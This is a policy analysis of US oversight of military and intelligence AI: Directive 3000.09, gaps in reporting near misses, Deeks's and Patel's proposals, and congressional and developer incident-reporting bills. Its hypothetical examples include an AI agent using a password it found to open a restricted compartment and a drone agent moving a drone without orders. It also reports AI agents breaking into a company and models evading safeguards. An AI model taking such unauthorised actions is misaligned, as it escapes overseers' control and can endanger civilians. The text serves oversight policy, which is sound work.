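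The official may have been describing current practice. Just Security found no reports that the United States has authorised offensive, fully autonomous weapons for deployment, but it also found no statement from the department that it has not. An operator who approves each target has a chance to notice an error before the weapon fires, whereas the last human decision about an autonomous weapon may come hours earlier and depends on what the approving officials and the commander already know about how the weapon behaves.

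### What happens when a fielded weapon changes or misbehaves

The directive covers behaviour that appears only after a weapon is fielded. The military service that owns the weapon must monitor for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding.

Changes to a weapon can require new tests or a new senior review. After the initial operational tests, any further change requires testing to ensure that critical safety features still work, and any new operating state requires extra tests as the director decides. A new senior review is required only when the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon. The directive does not specify who decides whether a change is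 that large. A service could make twenty small software updates, none large enough to require a new review, and end up with a weapon very different from the one officials approved.

The directive does not explicitly require operators to report unexpected behaviour found after fielding, or the service to tell the officials who approved the weapon. Its definition of "failure" would suit such a requirement, since it covers any inability of a system to perform as intended or designed, including in unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The nearest provision to a reporting requirement makes the Chief Digital and AI Officer responsible for monitoring AI in these weapons and advising the Secretary of Defense, but it does not require units to send that officer their reports.

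Suppose that, after desert tests, the three officials approve a munition that hunts air-defence radars. On its first mission near a port, it turns towards a civilian harbour radar, and the operator aborts the attack in time. Nothing is damaged, so there is no mishap to investigate, and a watch officer may decide the event needs no urgent operational report. Engineers adjust the software, testers confirm that the safety features still work, and the munition returns to service. Everyone could have complied with the directive without telling the officials that the weapon they approved had mistaken a civilian radar for a military one.

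If the munition had hit the harbour, the Pentagon would probably have heard within minutes. The reporting gap is therefore widest for near misses, which offer the chance to correct a wrong approval with the least harm. The department could close this gap by requiring the services to tell the approving officials whenever a weapon's behaviour contradicts one of their findings.

A U.S. Senate bill (2026) published on Senator Chris Coons's website would require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI, making it more likely that someone notices a fault. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would add a duty to report incidents, according to NOTUS.

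### The revision due in September 2026

In NSPM-11, the White House ordered the Secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and then review it every year. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and be consistent with the memorandum's policy of removing unnecessary barriers to deployment.

The 2023 directive appears to have still been the latest public version in early December 2026. On 2 December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported deadlines for the military's planned command for drones and robots but did not mention a new directive. Her article was about the command, so this is only weak evidence that no revision exists. The department could also have issued a revision without publishing it, although it cleared the 2023 text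 for public release. It must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, so some members may know more than the public does.

A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite. He worried that the department would compress testing or reduce the role of human judgement, leading to friendly fire and civilian deaths. An accident in an allied country could also lead the United States to lose its bases there or its access to the country's airspace. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

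Gallego's strongest point is about adversaries, because it shows how a technical weakness could become a diplomatic one. A foreign service that tricked a weapon into attacking a village would know the cause at once, while American officials might spend weeks investigating. Gallego asked six questions, including how the department was balancing rapid adoption against this danger and whether its autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, and requested answers by 26 June. About a week after the letter, NOTUS reported that he had not received a reply.

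Gallego was writing about a revision that nobody outside the department had seen. He also told NOTUS that taking humans out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war, but the 2023 text already allows weapons that select their own targets. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would prefer that Congress pass a law establishing the human role in decisions to use force, which would protect that role from later revisions of the directive.

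### Software that may fall outside the definitions

Cyber weapons have been exempt from this senior review since 2012. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an official explained that other policies cover them. Those policies may be adequate, but an AI agent that chose which enemy networks to attack and then attacked them would not need the review's three signatures, even if it could shut down a hospital by mistake.

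Targeting software is harder to classify. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that software commanding many drones can select and engage targets in the directive's sense. The department still tends to look for autonomy in the drone or missile, they write, even though the decision to strike may come from the software directing it. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands one.

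The proposed definition would close one gap but leave another. If the software only recommends targets and an officer approves each one, a human still selects the target, so the software would not count as autonomous. At most it would be part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which must pass tests but does not need senior review. Yet an officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may add little judgement.

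AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude have already helped troops identify likely targets in the war with Iran, according to NOTUS, and their use came under scrutiny after the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility. The reported cause was outdated data, which a review of the missile would not have caught. A House proposal reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force.

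Just Security favours clearer definitions over a complete rewrite, and gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected. If not, the drones have become autonomous weapons mid-mission, possibly without senior review. The operator would also have trouble deciding whether there was anything unexpected to report.

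### The case for a faster review

Hegseth said when he announced the new command on 30 September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Most drones depend on a radio link to an operator, and an enemy can make them useless by jamming it. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and warns that Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. CSIS also acknowledges that nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous drone, although Russia has come closest.

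More weapons are likely to need review. The new command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and its planners are designing a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and other weapons by fiscal 2028. Every new design that isn't exempt must go to the same few officials, and the directive sets no deadline for their answer.

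Officials could cut some of the delay without weakening the review. Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone equipment, described by ExecutiveGov, calls for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Similar rules could work for autonomous weapons if officials treated a new environment as a material change, since a program that recognises tanks in the desert may fail in snow. CSIS wants the military to experiment with autonomy in training and exercises, which the directive already allows without the approval required for fielding.

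The memo's interim approvals would carry more risk if applied to autonomous weapons. They let operators use equipment when testing points to low or manageable risk, while officials finish the longer-term paperwork. Early missions would therefore become part of the evidence for final approval, and the approving officials would need prompt reports of near misses as well as accidents. The 2023 directive does not require anyone to send them these reports.

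## The view that Congress and independent overseers must be told

The officials who approve autonomous weapons, the commanders who use them and the AI officers who oversee them all work for the President. If they misjudge a system or would rather not discuss it, people outside the executive branch may not find out. Some critics therefore want unexpected behaviour reported to Congress, which controls funding, and to watchdogs who have access to classified information and some independence from the agencies they inspect.

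### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, argues for this view in detail in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. The outer box is classification, which hides a decision from the public and from most officials. The inner box is the AI model, which even its designers may be unable to explain. In a podcast about the book, also titled *The Double Black Box*, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) discuss how the two boxes affect each institution that normally checks the executive.

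Secrecy and opaque AI are each easier to deal with alone. If a general orders a secret strike, a committee can summon him to a closed hearing and ask why. If a civilian agency's software wrongly refuses benefits, the people it refused can complain, compare their cases and sue. But when an opaque model contributes to a secret strike, the committee may question the general and learn only that the system recommended the target. The engineers who might investigate further may lack the clearance to see the case.

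Deeks judges the damage against four values: whether officials act lawfully, act competently, have to justify their decisions, and can be held accountable. She chose procedural values because people who disagree about what the government should do may still agree on how it should do it.

Government lawyers have difficulty early on, because they cannot easily trace the data used to train a model, especially if a contractor trained it. They may also see a system only after an agency has bought it. Members of Congress may not know why a weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or whether AI helped to write an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks's main example is an autonomous cyber tool that reacts to another country's tool so quickly that the two states are in a conflict before Congress has debated the use of force.

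Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Deeks, objected that people are black boxes too. A government lawyer might trust a model trained on the law of war more than a tired officer who invents reasons afterwards. Deeks accepted that AI might one day cause fewer civilian casualties than people do. But when answers seem unreasonable, a committee can keep questioning a cabinet secretary more easily than it could a machine.

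She also cited an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues, who asked 52 programmers in three groups to write software to enforce a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. The groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers, partly because the programmers had to decide whether three seconds of speeding counted as much as three minutes. The law of war is far less precise than a speed limit, so a claim that a system "complies with the law" depends on many small choices, and an overseer has reason to ask who made them.

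### Deeks's remedies

Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, mainly systems that can kill people or lead to their detention. Her model is the law on covert action, under which the President must approve each operation in a written finding and inform the intelligence committees. The President would likewise approve the riskiest uses of AI, on the advice of several agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. Certain decisions would also require a notice like the one due within 48 hours under the War Powers Resolution of 1973 when forces enter hostilities.

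The statute would keep AI out of nuclear command and control and create a joint committee on AI. Deeks also proposes an expert oversight board inside the executive branch and asks agencies to explain publicly how they test their data and train their staff.

Rozenshtein pointed out that these measures open the outer box but leave the inner one shut. Deeks largely agreed, though she saw two indirect ways in. If committees regularly ask why a system chose one target over another, officials have a reason to buy systems that give some explanation. Congress can also cut off money for a system until its accuracy improves. Members can use that power without understanding how the model works, but they need to know how often it goes wrong, so someone has to report and count the errors.

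Her approvals would miss some of the anomalies that worry security staff. An AI agent that looks up the owner of a cargo ship cannot kill or detain anyone, so the President would not have to approve it, even if it logs in with a password it finds along the way.

### Patel's review

In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Faiza Patel (2025) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, accepts Deeks's diagnosis but doubts that some of the remedies would work. Patel writes that reporting to Congress would be an improvement, but that the laws Deeks uses as models assume separate, identifiable actions. A covert operation starts when a President approves it, whereas a system that supports battlefield command may run day and night, with no obvious point at which to notify Congress. Congress would have to decide which AI-assisted decisions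 or incidents it wanted to hear about, and whether it also needed inventories, case studies or simulations.

Her objection applies much more strongly to notices of AI use than to notices of AI anomalies. Even a program that runs continuously produces a distinct event when it moves a drone without orders or opens a file outside its task. A gradual decline, such as a program missing more vehicles each week, has no distinct event to report, so Congress would have to set a threshold, such as a certain rise in the error rate.

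Patel is also less hopeful that agencies will volunteer information. She would rather compel them, and cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises surveillance in secret. Congress required the government to review the court's significant opinions for declassification, and the published parts showed how some programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the court. Officials had kept those programmes hidden for years, so Patel reasons that they could release more about AI than they usually say they can.

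Deeks expects the same court to ask about training data and error rates when the government relies on AI in an application. Patel is not sure it would, and suggests that Congress make such disclosures mandatory. She also suggests that the court examine AI in its periodic reviews of Section 702, a programme of warrantless surveillance that targeted nearly 300,000 foreigners abroad in 2024. The court depends heavily on what agencies tell it, as the NSA's compliance failures of 2009 showed.

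Deeks also considers companies as a possible check on the government, but Patel thinks firms pressing for more military AI and less regulation are unlikely to restrain a government that buys from them. She trusts the agencies' own privacy and civil liberties offices more, if Congress guarantees them a minimum staff, including some dedicated to AI, and lets them report directly to its committees.

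In two of her proposals, Patel wanted agencies to publish summaries of their inventories of high-impact AI and as much as possible of their oversight officials' annual reports. NSM-25 had required agencies to produce the inventories and reports, but NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026. Unless the unpublished governance policy restores these requirements, Congress would now have to order agencies to produce the documents as well as publish them.

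### What the law already requires

No public statute specifically requires the executive branch to tell Congress when an AI system on a classified network behaves unexpectedly, though several broader duties could apply.

| Law | What Congress must be told about | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 3091 and 3092 | Intelligence activities, including significant intelligence failures | Intelligence committees | None in days; the committees must be "fully and currently informed" |
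| 50 U.S.C. 3091 | Illegal intelligence activities and the steps taken to correct them | Intelligence committees | Promptly |
| 10 U.S.C. 130f | Sensitive military operations | Defence committees | 48 hours after the operation |
| 10 U.S.C. 395 | Sensitive military cyber operations | Defence committees | 48 hours after the operation |
| 10 U.S.C. 130g | Waivers under Directive 3000.09 | Defence committees | 30 days after the waiver |

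The widest reporting duty is the duty to keep the intelligence committees informed. Section 3091 places it on the President, and section 3092 on the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies involved in intelligence. A report on a significant failure must be in writing and explain why the failure matters. Agency heads must also hand over material on intelligence activities, other than covert actions, when either committee asks for it. They may act with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, which gives a reluctant agency some room to delay.

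Congress enacted the proposal for a new section 130g as section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an unofficial copy of the text. The act became law on 18 December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). If a deputy secretary lets an autonomous weapon skip senior review, the Secretary must tell the defence committees why, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The same section adds legal reviews to the department's existing reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons.

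Members can therefore learn that officials waived a review. But neither section 130g nor any other duty in the table requires a later notice just because the weapon behaved unexpectedly.

The fiscal 2026 act also requires intelligence agencies to track and evaluate the performance of the AI they buy or build, including its safety and lawfulness, and to develop testing standards for widely available models. Tech Policy Press's *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* calls these requirements "threadbare" compared with the 2024 guidance. They are still useful to Congress because they oblige agencies to create performance records that the intelligence committees can request under section 3092.

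### Whether an anomaly without visible harm counts

The requirement to keep Congress "fully and currently informed" of all intelligence activities could, if read literally, cover every odd log entry. Agencies cannot report that much and do not try to. They use Intelligence Community Directive 112, the Director of National Intelligence's rule on notifying Congress, to decide what is significant. Its examples of a significant intelligence failure include a systemic loss of classified information, a potentially pervasive failure of a collection system, and major analytical errors that affect national security policy.

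In the invented example, the agent found a password and opened a closed compartment to identify a ship's owner. Its answer was right and nobody saw anything they should not have seen, so a single case would not look like a significant failure. The analyst could report it as an illegal activity, but she would get the same reply as in the intelligence oversight channel, that this was a routine security lapse. If the agent had done the same in six units, the case for telling the committees would be much stronger, but somebody would first have to connect the six entries.

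The program that misses vehicles under snow would probably qualify for reporting only after its errors had caused harm. Section 3092 applies to significant failures, and a count that is a few vehicles short becomes significant when a commander or policymaker relies on it, by which time the program may have been wrong for months.

Military anomalies fit even less well. Section 130f chiefly covers lethal or capture operations outside declared theatres of active armed conflict, so it would not cover an agent that moves an unarmed surveillance drone on its own initiative. Nor would it usually cover the hypothetical munition that turned towards a civilian harbour radar before its operator aborted the attack. If the munition's mission did require a notice, the department would have to report the operation, but not what part AI played in it. Members could read the notice and still not know that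 there was an AI incident to investigate, which is the problem Deeks describes.

The cyber provision comes closest to basing notice on an event's risk. Section 395 can require notice of an operation against a country with which the United States is not openly fighting when officials rate its risk of side effects or retaliation as medium or high, even if nothing goes wrong. An AI agent's unauthorized attack on a foreign network might still fall outside the definition, which covers operations that the armed forces carry out with an intended effect. A lawyer would have to decide whether the armed forces had intended any effect.

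### The defence bills for fiscal 2027

The House and Senate have both drafted provisions under which AI anomalies would be recorded even if no harm has occurred. The provisions are in competing versions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defence policy.

The House version would establish a programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Department of Defense. It would cover development, testing, procurement, fielding and operation, according to the summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), called the programme the first of its kind and said the proposal protected disclosures but left other details vague.

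Protection for people who report matters a great deal to an analyst whose supervisor has told her to drop the subject, since she may now have no specific rule to cite. But the committee's summary mentions only a programme within the department and no recipient in Congress. The members who created the new system might learn of a fault reported through it only if they asked.

Democrats Sara Jacobs and George Whitesides and Republican Nathaniel Moran also introduced the programme in the House as a separate bill. Jacobs argued that AI failures at the Pentagon can be deadly and "could even pull the United States into a war", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures* (2026). The bill would cover risks from people and machines working together. This is sensible because a model can give two officers the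 same answer and only one of them may check it.

The Senate committee's version is more specific. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The munition that almost attacked the harbour would belong there even though its operator stopped it, and so would the drone agent if the final definitions covered it. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets, which investigators could examine.

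The Senate text would also write the senior review of autonomous weapons into law, so that a Secretary could not drop it by rewriting Directive 3000.09. Senator Gallego had worried about that kind of revision. The text would require that operators be able to intervene, and it would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from nuclear targeting. Much of the language came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

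Both bills support military use of AI. The Senate committee wants the department to "maximize uses" of AI. It also calls for a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The House bill would have the chief AI officer write a framework for bringing new models into service quickly. It mostly directs the Pentagon to update its own policy on autonomous weapons, with less detail and more deference than the Senate bill.

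A separate Senate proposal from Banks and Gillibrand would place reporting duties on the companies. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, which also covers incident reports from developers.

MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed its bill on 22 July 2026. Eight days earlier, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to open debate on its own version, short of the 60 votes needed, because Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's cost. The Senate had still not begun debate by early November, according to MeriTalk.

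On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the defence bill had "come together" and could pass if attached to other legislation. He hoped to attach it to a measure to fund the government after 11 December, and thought the text might appear that weekend (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). At that point neither AI reporting scheme was law, and the negotiators could keep one, merge the two or drop both. The bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

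### Who in Congress would act on a report

A report to Congress goes to particular committees. The intelligence committees would hear about a fault in an intelligence agency's model, while the armed services and appropriations committees would hear about a fault in a weapon. If the Army and the CIA used the same model, each group of committees might learn about only part of the problem.

Deeks's joint committee is meant to fix this, and some Democrats support the idea. The party won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement over whether to create a new AI committee. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee, but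 he lost the leadership race to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Whitesides and Moran, two sponsors of the incident programme, lead it with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. They want it to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. Members would use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the cause and advise Congress on a response.

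The caucus has members from both parties and could move faster than a committee that has to schedule a hearing. But it is an informal group that cannot issue subpoenas, no law requires agencies to notify it, and membership does not give anyone access to a classified compartment. It could be useful within a day if a model failed publicly, as when a company disclosed a break-in by its own AI agents. For a failure on a top-secret network, the caucus would have to rely on a member who also sat on the right committee and could not freely brief the others.

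### Inspectors general and the privacy board

An inspector general can investigate a single case more deeply than a committee usually can. The office has investigators with clearances, a right to the agency's records and power to subpoena documents from contractors. When inspectors general find a particularly serious or flagrant problem, they can report it at once to the agency head, who must send the report to Congress within seven days. Unlike the urgent-concern procedure, this does not need a whistleblower, so an inspector general who noticed the password entries during a routine audit could start it alone.

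Inspectors general have been in a weaker position since the dismissals of January 2025. A judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but let them stand, so successors know that the law may not protect their jobs. In a speech to senior officers that September, Secretary Hegseth promised "no more anonymous complaints" to inspectors general. He was mainly concerned with complaints against commanders, but his promise could also discourage an analyst from reporting an AI system that her commander likes.

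The agencies' privacy and civil liberties offices have lost people too. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security moved to dismiss nearly everyone in its civil rights office, and that July Patel wrote that the administration was making sweeping cuts to oversight staff. Federal law often requires an agency to have a privacy or civil liberties officer but doesn't guarantee an office to support that officer, so Patel wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels.

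Deeks's model for an expert board is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes and can read classified files. It has some experience with AI, having published a report on facial recognition at airports in 2025. The board has five seats, filled from both parties, and needs three members for a quorum. President Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one member. A judge ordered two of them reinstated in May, but an appeals court suspended the order, and by July 2025 the board again lacked a quorum. The President must nominate new members and the Senate must confirm them.

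Even a full board would be poorly suited to overseeing most of these anomalies, because its statute concerns privacy and civil liberties in efforts against terrorism. It could examine a model that searched Americans' messages for terrorist contacts, but it has no obvious authority over a munition that mistakes one radar for another or an agent researching Chinese shipping. Patel therefore thinks Congress would have to expand the board's mission and resources before the board could oversee national security AI generally.

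GAO has fared better than these bodies, perhaps because it works for Congress and the President cannot dismiss its auditors. Its October 2026 audit revealed doubts about the Pentagon's monitoring that no agency had made public, but it relied on a survey that was by then more than a year old. GAO can tell Congress whether the Pentagon would notice an anomaly, but its reports usually come too late to help with a particular one.

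### Leaks, speed, expertise and the President's authority

Officials who resist telling Congress often cite leaks. A report on an AI fault could reveal which agency uses which model, or teach a foreign service how to trick it, and every extra reader adds some risk. But the intelligence committees already receive far more sensitive material, and the law on covert action lets a President limit the most delicate notices to eight congressional leaders. Section 3091 also states that nothing in the National Security Act authorizes withholding information from the committees on the grounds that it must be kept secret.

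Congress also needs less detail than an engineer who has to repair a model. In the case of the stray password, a committee mainly needs to know that an agent used credentials nobody gave it, how often this happened, and whether the agent is still running. Staff could remove the ship, the compartment and the source, and the notice would still be useful.

The objection that notices would slow operations is weaker, because the existing 48-hour notices are sent after an operation. The volume of reports is a more serious worry. More than a million of the department's staff have used its unclassified AI platform, and if every strange answer produced a letter to Congress, there would be too many to read. For cyber operations, Congress receives prompt notice of sensitive cases and quarterly briefings on overall activity. With the same arrangement for AI, members could see a system's slow decline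 or a repeated oddity in the quarterly figures, and they would be notified separately if an agent acted outside its authority on a weapons network.

Critics can fairly ask whether members of Congress would understand what they read. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science. Deeks herself describes Congress as under-resourced and too politically divided to regulate such systems easily, and Patel doubts that members and staff have the expertise to evaluate detailed information on AI. GAO's specialists can supply some of that expertise. Members also need less expertise to act on a rising error rate than to judge a model's design.

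The hardest objection is that the Constitution gives the President control over national security information, as executive branch lawyers have long argued. Presidents of both parties have signed reporting requirements while reserving a right to withhold information. In January 1986, President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. Members learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine revealed them. Congress tightened the covert action law in 1991, but the law still depends on the President obeying it.

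Coons, whose bill shaped the Senate's AI provisions, made a similar point about limits on the war with Iran, saying that the President's constitutional powers make them difficult to enforce, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify*. A duty to report is easier to defend than a limit on fighting, because it leaves every military decision with the President. Congress can also penalise officials for failing to report. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's defence bill restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives, and members could impose the same restriction when a report on AI incidents is late.

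Congress and independent overseers must first want the information. Deeks concedes that Congress may be reluctant to slow anything down because both parties want to stay ahead of China. She responds that allies may refuse to work with systems they consider unlawful, and that foreign buyers may prefer well-tested American systems to less reliable Chinese ones. Voters may matter more, since more than half of respondents in an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in November. The poll did not separate concern about military AI from concern about electricity bills, so the new majority cannot tell from it how much of that concern extends to classified networks.

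## What developers should report and what say they should keep

A congressional committee can demand to know why a model misbehaved, but the people most likely to know work for the company that trained it. They have tested the model for months and often hear how it behaves for other customers, so they may recognise a serious fault from a log entry that an analyst would only find odd.

Most people in this debate agree that developers should tell the government what they know, though they disagree about whether the law should require it. They disagree much more about whether a developer should be able to see how the government uses its model, or forbid some of those uses. The Trump administration wants developers to share information but not to limit how the government uses their models. Its Super Intelligence Force has told companies not to delay reporting incidents, while NSPM-11 requires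 them to get the government's approval before materially changing a model that forces depend on.

### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

The Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, would apply to the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. It would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, Vincent reports.

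Some of the duties would apply even when nothing had gone wrong. A company would have to describe its security practices and disclose who has access to its models' weights, the numerical values learned in training, which anyone would need to run a copy of a model. It would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. At least every 90 days, it would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

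A company would also have to report certain events. It would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights. It would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying model behavior, counted from when it discovered that the issue was material. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office described an earlier bill of hers in almost the same words, so the deadlines in the newer text may differ in detail.

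The seven-day period could start late. Suppose a company's engineers see a model log in with a password it found during a test, then spend three weeks deciding whether this matters. As Vincent describes the rule, the seven days would begin only when they decided that it did.

The $100 million threshold could also exempt some models. The department's four contracts of July 2025 each had a ceiling of $200 million, but actual spending could be lower, so the rules would have to specify which figure counts. A young company with a $40 million contract could have its model on a secret network and not have to report anything under this bill.

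The two sponsors emphasise different dangers. Banks told Vincent that adversaries are working to steal American technology and that the Pentagon needs to be able to stop insider threats. Gillibrand objected to the military deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The difference could affect how the Pentagon applies the law, because theft is much easier to define than worrying behaviour. If the Pentagon focused mainly on spies, it could write precise rules for stolen model weights and let companies decide which behaviour to report.

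### Who would receive the reports

Vincent's article has the companies reporting to the department and its leadership, but does not name an office. Gillibrand's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), does. She introduced it alone on 2 June. Companies would report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, currently Emil Michael, and the Secretary would have to pass their reports to:

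- the contracting officer for the company's contract
- the CDAO, the department's AI office
- the department's chief information officer
- the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment
- the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center
- the commander of Cyber Command
- the heads of any other offices or agencies that the Secretary chooses

Under this list, reports would go to people who can change a contract or compare faults across the department. But the bill sets no deadline for passing them on, and apart from Cyber Command, the list leaves out the commanders whose units use the models. If a developer reported that its agent tends to use passwords it finds, an intelligence unit running that agent would find out only if one of these offices told the unit.

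The bill would also require the Secretary to notify the armed services committees within seven days after the Secretary receives a company's first report or the department discovers a covered incident itself. On a classified network, the department's own discoveries may matter more than company reports. An analyst's log entry could lead to a notice to Congress even if the developer never heard about the incident.

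The bill's covered incidents include "unauthorized autonomous action", deceptive behaviour and the evasion of safeguards, if they are materially concerning. An agent that moves a surveillance drone without instructions would likely count. A program that slowly gets worse at finding vehicles would probably fall outside the bill, which applies to general-purpose and other large-scale models that the Secretary designates.

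Under Gillibrand's text, the seven days begin when the company discovers behaviour that official guidance lists or that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material". This is stricter than the rule in Vincent's account of the newer bill. The engineers in the password example could not delay their report by debating for three weeks, since a reasonable person would probably see the problem on the first day.

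However, a company would not have to report behaviour that it had already disclosed to the department. This would avoid repeated reports of the same behaviour, but a company that had mentioned it in one paragraph of a long technical document could also be excused from reporting later cases. The bill also would not require any disclosure inconsistent with the protection of classified information. A company whose cleared employee saw a fault in a classified programme with restricted access might argue that it could report almost nothing. The Secretary would have to write procedures for handling classified reports, which could solve this problem if they gave the company a secure way to send the details.

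In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's AI contractors on insider threats and espionage. His proposal concerns disloyal employees and spies more than the behaviour of models, so it would not mainly address agents that overstep their instructions.

### Rules for developers in general

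Several other measures apply to developers whether or not they sell to the military. The closest to national security is Executive Order 14409, which the President signed on 2 June 2026. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) explains that, under the order, the NSA decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", and their developers may submit them for government review before release. MeriTalk reports that developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

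Unlike an incident report, this kind of access lets government testers look for bad behaviour themselves, without waiting for a company to decide that something is material. But they test the model before anyone has connected it to real files, accounts and drones, and an agent may behave well for 30 days without ever coming across an unattended password. Companies may also have trouble knowing what the government is looking for. On 4 August, Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators complained of "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

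Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want to make the review compulsory. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. MeriTalk reports that substantial modifications would also need review. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

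The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, is broader. It would require developers to report AI incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If the Pentagon were using that model during an operation, the two departments would have to decide quickly whether to keep it running.

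The bill may change considerably. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for language on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Representative Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic co-author, is working on a version with wider incident reporting that would override only less strict state laws. She may advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

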